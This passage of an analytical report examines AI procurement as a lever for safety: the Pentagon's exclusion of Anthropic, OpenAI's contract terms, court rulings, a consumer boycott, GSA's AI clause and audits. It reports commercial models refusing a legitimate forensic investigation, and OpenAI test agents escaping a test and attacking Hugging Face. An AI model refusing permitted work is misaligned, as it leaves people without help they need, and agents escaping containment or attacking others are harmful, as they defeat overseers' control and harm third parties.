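That autumn the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts, and in March the General Services Administration proposed one for civilian agencies. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI surveillance could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

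Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a legal category for suppliers that could compromise sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might use emergency powers to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential rather than dangerous.

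Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to impose so broad a ban. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

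Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

### What OpenAI's terms allowed

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named three uses it would not permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

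The contract also let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", as Hegseth had demanded. It prohibited using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore added no requirement for human control beyond those rules.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would run its models only in the cloud, where it could operate its own safety filters and check for violations, and its security-cleared staff would be involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract didn't allow. That may be true of most such weapons, though one with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from the cloud. Anthropic set broader limits but couldn't see how the department used Claude or block a prohibited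 use. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that its limits would be easier to enforce.

Amodei didn't accept this. In a leaked internal memo, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo in a statement Anthropic published.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the contract, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The two sides hadn't yet formally signed the new wording when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it the next day. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered.

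The new wording didn't change the clause on weapons, and it bans only intentional surveillance, so lawyers could dispute whether it protects Americans whose data the department collects while watching foreigners. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further questions about how willing the company was to do what the government wanted. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because they have seen only extracts from the contract and can't observe how the department uses the system.

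### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The first law deals with the risk of an adversary sabotaging a military system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would do so. The government conceded that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department could still choose any AI supplier it liked.

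Because of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion. They gave more weight to the danger of interfering with the military's AI supply during a conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

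On 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that this law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found it reasonable for the department to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it less convincing because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling because she thought the second law required malicious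 intent too.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, since the negotiations had been polite and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The Washington majority decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority's reading is more worrying for other developers. If Lin is right, they could avoid retaliation by keeping quiet, but under the majority's reading an agency can lawfully exclude a developer for keeping a limit on how customers use its model.

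Anthropic needed to win both cases but won only one. The injunction in California still blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force. Contractors have to remove Claude from their work for the department if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The department had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its dealings with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably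 agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. No later decision appears to have been reported as of December.

### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Much like a buyer coalition, the department set a condition, refused a seller that didn't meet it, and gave the work to one that did. But its condition was that the seller remove limits. Buyers can use their purchasing power to enforce whatever they want, and they may not want safety.

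Whether OpenAI undercut Anthropic depends on how its contract works in practice. If OpenAI's terms allow uses that Anthropic prohibited, the department got permission for them from a supplier with lower standards, and Anthropic's refusal changed only the supplier. If OpenAI's filters and staff prevent those uses, the department accepted similar limits from a different company.

The department's own spending gave it little power over Anthropic, since their agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. Most of the threat came from other buyers that the government could pressure into leaving. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched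 to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

A safety coalition could increase its power in the same way, by requiring its members' suppliers to follow the standard too. But Hegseth's broadest order had no legal basis, and private companies that tried something similar could face a competition case.

Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do. But it doesn't justify stopping a company that makes military boots from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

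Agencies could also use the Washington ruling against any other American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A developer that accepted a coalition's limits on military use might then lose government work, so the coalition's business would have to be worth more to the developer than that work.

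A developer with an especially capable model has some protection, because a buyer finds it hard to keep up a boycott without a good substitute. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed senior officials on it. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began to use it while the department still officially considered Anthropic a security risk.

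### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT began in early February, before OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Trump. They also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model, according to Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026). The boycott therefore wasn't purely about safety, and it's unclear what OpenAI could have done to satisfy everyone who joined.

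The campaign first claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, a figure that Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* notes nobody could independently verify. After the Pentagon deal, it claimed 1.5 million "actions" and then 2.5 million. If the last figure includes the early pledges, more than a quarter of it predates the deal. Sign-ups and shares also counted as actions, so one person may have been counted several times.

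Even so, the claim puts an upper limit on the lost subscriptions. If all 2.5 million actions were cancellations of a $20 monthly plan, and nobody came back for a year, OpenAI would lose $600 million, or about 3% of the $20 billion in yearly revenue it had reached by the end of 2025. If one in ten actions was such a cancellation, the loss would be $60 million, or 0.3%.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract wasn't large either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) describes the deal as a revision of a one-year contract from June 2025, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would lose the same amount if about 830,000 people cancelled a $20-a-month plan for a year. So the campaign could have made the contract unprofitable if a third of its claimed actions had been lasting cancellations. But the company may have valued good relations with the government far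 more than the contract.

### What the app data can show

Sensor Tower, an app analytics company outside the campaign, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. It also estimated that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, roughly doubling its daily US downloads over the two days.

The uninstall figure sounds dramatic, but it means little without the number of uninstalls on an ordinary day:

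extra uninstalls = 2.95 × uninstalls on the day before

If 20,000 people had removed the app the day before, the increase was 59,000. If 200,000 had, the increase was 590,000. Even the larger number is tiny compared with the more than 900 million people worldwide who, according to KTVU, used ChatGPT each week at the time.

Uninstalling an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Some people who deleted ChatGPT may have kept paying by mistake, used it in a browser or reinstalled it a week later, while others had never paid. Estimating lost revenue would require knowing how many paying customers left, the price of their plans and how long they stayed away, none of which can be worked out from a one-day percentage.

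Claude's downloads rose and the app reached first place in Apple's App Store, which is better evidence that people were trying an alternative. But a smaller app needs fewer new users to double its downloads. The first increase came on the day of Trump's order, when few people could have heard about OpenAI's deal. Some of the new users were probably supporting Anthropic or curious about a company in the news.

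### Users and revenue after the boycott

ChatGPT later passed a billion weekly users. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, exceeded $40 billion by mid-August, according to The Business Times. One unconfirmed report in late September put it near $70 billion. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February, and a source quoted by Reuters said it had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

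The boycott didn't stop OpenAI from growing, but these totals don't show whether it slowed that growth. If ChatGPT reached 1.03 billion users but would have reached 1.05 billion without the boycott, the campaign would have reduced its users by 20 million even though the total rose. To measure the effect, researchers would need a comparison group, such as people in places that heard little about the campaign. Nobody appears to have published a study of ChatGPT like the earlier one of Spotify.

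Anthropic's growth is also poor evidence that the boycott worked. If a million people had switched to Claude and paid $20 a month, they would have added $240 million to its annual revenue, less than half of 1% of the increase since February. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and it was growing quickly anyway.

### What the boycott changed

The clearest change was the new contract wording, which OpenAI announced within days of the original deal, saying it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The Decoder attributes the change to public criticism from OpenAI's employees and to users who cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude. Employees and users were protesting while journalists were also questioning the deal, so we can't tell how much the cancellations mattered.

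Employees may have had more influence than customers, because an AI developer would struggle to replace its best researchers. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. OpenAI probably gave up little with its concession, as Spotify did with its podcast notices, because it had already said that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

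The boycott didn't end the Pentagon contract. It may have moved some customers to Claude, but there is no good estimate of how many stayed with it. The campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). A company preparing to sell shares may be more sensitive to bad publicity than its revenue figures suggest, but there is no record of a further concession.

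### After the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face in July gave customers a more direct reason to worry about safety than the Pentagon contract had. No public data appear to show that consumers or firms left OpenAI because of the attack, or left any other developer after the year's other incidents. There seems to be no estimate of cancellations comparable to the app data from February, and no survey that asked business customers about the attack.

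Some firms may still have left. A firm may wait until its contract ends, or quietly send more of its work to another model. OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing after the attack, but as with the boycott, we don't know how fast it would have grown without it.

Customers may have reacted only weakly, though. They could keep using OpenAI's products without noticing any difference, and they could not easily tell whether another developer ran its internal tests more safely. Researchers could check for a reaction in billing records from companies that buy from several developers, comparing what they spent with each one before and after OpenAI admitted its agents' role.

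## AI purchasing rules, audits and cheaper alternatives

A firm worried about the Hugging Face attack could have added safety conditions to its next AI contract. The US government was rewriting its own AI contracts that summer, but mainly to protect its data and keep political bias out of the models' answers.

### From "any lawful purpose" to data protection

On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required suppliers to license their systems to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though it wouldn't have required suppliers to retrain their models.

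The exemption for retraining matters because developers restrict a model both by training it to decline some requests and by adding filters and usage rules around it. The draft would have left trained refusals alone but overridden the filters and rules, including limits like the two that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon. A developer that relied on filters would have lost most of its safeguards, though it could have kept the same caution by training it into the model.

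*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, concluded that the draft clause overrode vendors' safety policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) that companies would have to disable guardrails they considered necessary. Contractors were also unhappy that the draft banned all foreign AI components, even open-source ones.

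GSA published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped the open-ended licence and the ban on refusals. The government could use a system only for the purposes in the contract. Suppliers had to "maximize" their use of American models, but could include foreign components that created no risk of foreign control. They also had to ensure that their AI was truthful and politically neutral, a stricter duty than in the March draft, which had asked only for commercial efforts.

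GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The open-ended licence and the ban on refusals don't seem to have returned. The neutrality duty became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The final clause also covers fewer purchases. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data go into or come out of the model. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. An engineering firm that designs a bridge for an agency can therefore use a cheap, untested model internally without breaking the clause, although other rules on government information may still prevent this. The clause doesn't stop that firm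 from underbidding a rival that pays more for a safer model.

GSA could act this quickly because it issued the clause as a *class deviation*, which lets it depart from its regulations at once. Formal rulemaking was still to come in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Until then GSA can withdraw the clause, so a developer has reason to be cautious about expensive changes that would pay off only if it lasts for years.

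### What the government may test

The clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". The government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay to remove the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

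These rights are stronger than those most private buyers have. But neither FedScoop nor the lawyers' summaries mention a pass mark for safety, so the effect depends on what officials choose to test. An agency could suspend a model for explaining how to make a weapon, or for refusing too many ordinary questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), thinks that the final version is much less open to political misuse than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

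Under the March draft, the government would have tested the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That makes sense for a buyer checking its own purchase, but such a test would provide little information about the version other customers get.

Suppliers must also report any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails within seven days, and give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. The government can then decide whether to keep using the system, but the duty to report doesn't stop a developer from weakening the guardrails. The clause also requires an audit trail for systems that reason or act in several steps. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the trail has to summarise the recorded steps but doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

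### Training and security

One term does cover training, requiring suppliers to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. This could improve the answers officials get, but it doesn't require developers to test for dangerous abilities during training.

The White House budget office had already told agencies in December 2025 to demand information on how suppliers train their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The aim was to avoid buying AI with "ideological biases or social agendas". The guidance exempted national security systems and models with free, open-source licences. It shows that a purchasing rule can cover how models are trained if officials want it to.

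GSA's security terms protect government data. Suppliers must keep it separate from other customers' data, restrict who can see it and delete it when the contract ends. They must also report a security incident within 72 hours if it may affect government data. This reporting duty wouldn't apply if a thief copied a developer's whole model but left government data untouched. It also wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face unless the agents had reached government data.

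Even the duties in the clause don't bind every developer, because a contractor has to pass them on only to companies that handle government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, had argued for this, telling GSA that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had called the June requirements unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without signing a contract with its developer, so there may be nobody to accept the duties. The compromise is practical, but a rule tied to data handling can't govern how someone trained the model years earlier.

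*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, says contractors don't have to pass on the clause's terms about foreign ownership and control for a *fully open model*, whose developer has published its code and training data as well as its parameters. Open-weight models, whose training code and data are not public, get no such exception. Most of the well-known Chinese models are open-weight.

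### Cities and European public buyers

A city buying AI has less power over vendors than a federal agency does. In 2023 San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition, through which hundreds of American public agencies now share standard documents for buying AI. The best known is the AI FactSheet, on which vendors describe their system's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses, among other things. Each agency decides whether to use the form and whether to reject a vendor. The coalition is therefore far from being a group boycott, but a vendor that fills in the form badly may lose only one customer.

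The form saves effort for both vendors and cities, since a vendor can prepare one set of answers for many cities, but those answers are the vendor's own description of itself. A city can check a claimed accuracy rate by running the system on its own past cases, and it can see whether staff are able to overrule the system. It has no practical way to check what the developer trained the model on or who can copy the model's parameters. Self-reports can be badly wrong even when there are penalties for lying, as MORSECORP's cybersecurity score was.

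European public buyers have model contract clauses for AI, which a group supported by the European Commission revised in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records, allow human oversight and protect the system against attack. It also gives the buyer a right to audit the supplier, which a FactSheet alone does not provide.

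The clauses are voluntary and apply to the system the buyer orders, such as software that sorts benefit claims. For the underlying models, Europe relies on the AI Act itself, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any such model sold in the EU, whoever buys it, so a developer can't avoid them by giving up public customers. The law therefore does more for security during development than the purchasing clauses do.

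### Auditing the whole company

A proper audit could give buyers much of the information that a questionnaire can't. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its secrets and how its managers make safety decisions. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

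Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that audits can provide. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

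The earlier condition for a useful certificate also applies to these audits. In the AI developer example, the coalition's business was worth $1 billion a year in profit and safety work cost $400 million. Suppose the developer also loses $300 million in profit to faster rivals because of the safety work. Complying then pays only if an unsafe developer has less than a 30% chance of passing the audit. Nobody knows whether an audit at the lowest level is that reliable.

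Audits also go out of date. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want automatic monitoring between full audits, and findings that expire when the facts behind them change. An annual certificate attached to a three-year contract would fall well short of this.

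Insurers could reward audited developers too. Suppose an insurer covers a developer's losses up to $500 million, and estimates that the yearly chance of a loss that large is 2% without an audit and 1% with one. The audit reduces the insurer's expected yearly payout from $10 million to $5 million, so it can cut the premium by more than the $3 million the audit costs. But if an accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would still pay only $500 million, so its discount reflects very little of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

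Brundage and colleagues want governments to require both audits and explicit insurance cover for AI risks when they buy from leading developers, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence. But buyers can't demand a deep audit if too few people are qualified to do one, and demand that grows faster than the supply of auditors could encourage box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for accreditation, legal protection for honest auditors, research into better methods and a body to audit the auditors. They also want new ways of paying auditors, for reasons that the experiment in Gujarat showed.

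The paper has many authors, including some from organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, which would gain business from the proposal. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since most of it is about how to keep auditors honest. The paper sets out a plan, but there is no data yet on whether audited AI developers have fewer accidents.

### The certificate that firms already ask for

Business buyers who want a certificate today often ask for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Microsoft requires this certificate from some suppliers of AI systems for sensitive uses. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold it for some of their AI services.

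To get the certificate, a company has to assess its risks, assign responsibility, write policies and correct problems, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The standard doesn't limit what a model can do, and the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. The standard resembles Responsible Care in this respect, but adds an outside auditor. Certification may help a careless company become organised, but it doesn't prevent the company from releasing a dangerous model.

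Apparently no one has published a count of buyers that have rejected a supplier for lacking the certificate. If most leading sellers already have it, requiring it will mostly just shift buyers between sellers. The requirement could still affect small companies that build products on other people's models, because few of them would otherwise pay for an audit.

### For and against regulating through purchases

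Tomei et al. and the research centre CSET both want to use purchasing power to improve AI safety. Their argument is strongest where buyers already need safety information. For example, a hospital has to know how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes, and once the vendor has measured this for one hospital, it can easily share the result with others. Purchasing rules can also start before a legislature agrees on a law, as GSA's clause did.

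Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, thinks governments expect too much of AI purchasing rules. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he describes the hope of regulating AI by contract as a "regulatory hallucination". Public buyers often know much less about AI than their suppliers do, so they end up borrowing standards from the industry they are supposed to control. They also have a conflict of interest, because an agency that wants a system running by January has little reason to enforce a term that would delay it. He would give the job of regulating to an independent authority that isn't buying the systems.

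Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, has similar doubts about settling military AI policy by contract. A contract binds only the agency and company that sign it, and the public may never see it. She welcomed the removal of most of GSA's neutrality terms and told Will that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". She also worries that heavy demands could deter vendors from selling to the government.

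The history of GSA's clause supports the critics on most points. Within seven months, GSA proposed to override developers' safeguards, dropped the idea, tightened a vague duty of neutrality and then loosened it. It made these changes largely in response to suppliers' comments. But many of those comments improved the clause, and civil liberties groups had opposed the same terms. An independent authority would also need the industry's advice, and companies could lobby it too.

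Purchasing rules probably work best for things an official can define and test, such as whether a system leaks data. They are less suited to deciding how much risk society should accept from a new model, because the people who bear that risk aren't parties to the contract.

### Prices and the four-month lead

Buyers have to weigh every condition in a contract against the option of buying something cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro sells for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, so a firm that spends $1 million a year on Claude would save $500,000 a year by switching. If adapting and retesting its software takes $200,000 worth of engineers' time, the firm would recover that cost in about five months, provided the cheaper model does the work equally well and uses about as much computing per task.

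Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. A leading developer can charge more mainly because nobody else offers anything as good. If extra testing delays its release by a month while open-weight developers keep to their schedule, it loses about a quarter of its lead. A four-month delay would leave it selling a model about as good as one anybody could download.

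The open-weight developers might not keep to their schedule, though. Some of them train their models partly on the answers of leading models, so a later release of those models would delay them too. The four-month figure is an average based on test scores. An open model may match an older commercial one on tests but do worse on a company's real work, in which case the leader's advantage lasts longer.

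The short lag also limits what a refusal to sell can achieve. A developer might limit access to a model's hacking skills to trusted customers. But if open-weight models catch up in hacking as fast as they do overall, similar skills will be free to download about four months later. That may be long enough for software companies to fix the worst security flaws, but not for a country to replace its old computer systems.

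Firms take longer to switch models than individual subscribers do, because a firm may have written hundreds of instructions for one model and tested its products with them. GSA's clause makes switching easier for the government. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it requires suppliers to let agencies export their data in standard formats and forbids restrictions that materially impair a move to another service. As with chatbot subscriptions, easier switching would help both a coalition that threatens to leave and a cheaper developer that wants to win over the coalition's members.

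### How much revenue each buyer could withhold

Most groups of buyers would struggle to reach the 20% of a developer's revenue used in the earlier example. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about 25% of its revenue, so four or five firms might be enough. Without them, the coalition would have to recruit from the other 11,900 or so customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, which together bring in about 49% of revenue. If they all spent the same, it would take nearly 4,900 of them to reach 20%. In practice it would take far fewer, because some spend over $10 million, but the coalition would still be much larger and harder to organise than one of four or five firms.

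Subscribers could in theory reach 20% too, but practically all of them would have to leave, including staff whose employers pay for their seats.

Governments spend less on AI than their prominence suggests. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the company's reported annualised revenue of $65 billion in July 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Losing those payments would not matter to OpenAI, but it presumably hoped for later sales and a good relationship with the government, and breaking a safety rule would put both at risk.

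Comparable shares for OpenAI and for Google's AI models don't seem to be public. Google's calculation could be quite different because it can pay for AI development from its advertising business, so it has less reason to fear losing AI customers.

### Hugging Face's turn to GLM-5.2

After OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help with the forensic work of reconstructing the attack from the traces it left. Commercial models refused, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

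The refusals probably occurred because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator examining attack code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate need, and the products with these safeguards were useless for it. Running an open model on its own computers also let the company keep sensitive evidence in-house. At least for this job, the commercial developers lost a customer because of their safeguards, and the price of GLM-5.2 hardly mattered.

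This single case doesn't show how often such refusals drive customers away. Developers can also reduce the problem by checking who a customer is and giving trusted investigators fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a company under attack can't wait weeks for approval, so this helps only if customers are approved before they need it.

A coalition that demanded more refusals would make losses like this more likely. Customers would hardly notice a standard for protecting models against theft or isolating agents during tests. It would still raise prices or slow releases, but customers wouldn't have to switch to an open model to get their work done.

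### Which standards a developer could limit to coalition customers

Some standards let a developer change its product for coalition members and nobody else, while others don't:

| Standard | Could it apply to coalition customers only? |
|---|---|
| Filters and limits on use | Yes, the developer can set them for each account |
| Keeping customers' data separate and out of training | Yes |
| Notice when guardrails become weaker | Yes |
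| Safety tests before release | Partly, since the developer can sell outside buyers an untested version sooner |
| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | No, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy |
| Isolating AI agents during internal tests | No |
| Outside review of how the company uses its own AI | No |

Most of the main terms in GSA's clause resemble those in the first three rows. They benefit the agencies that buy under the clause, and a developer could offer them to the government without changing anything for its other customers.

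The last three rows cover dangers that can arise before a developer sells anything. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can do harm even if no outside customer ever uses it. A thief could steal it from the developer's computers the week it finishes training. Agents could escape during a test, as OpenAI's did. A developer could also use an unreleased model to write the code for the next one, which could then inherit a hidden fault.

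A contract for a finished model comes too late to prevent any of this. But buyers return every year for newer models, and a coalition could make each renewal depend on an audit of how the developer trained, tested and guarded the next one. The audit would have to start before the buyers knew whether they wanted that model, and someone would have to pay for it even if the buyers never bought the model.
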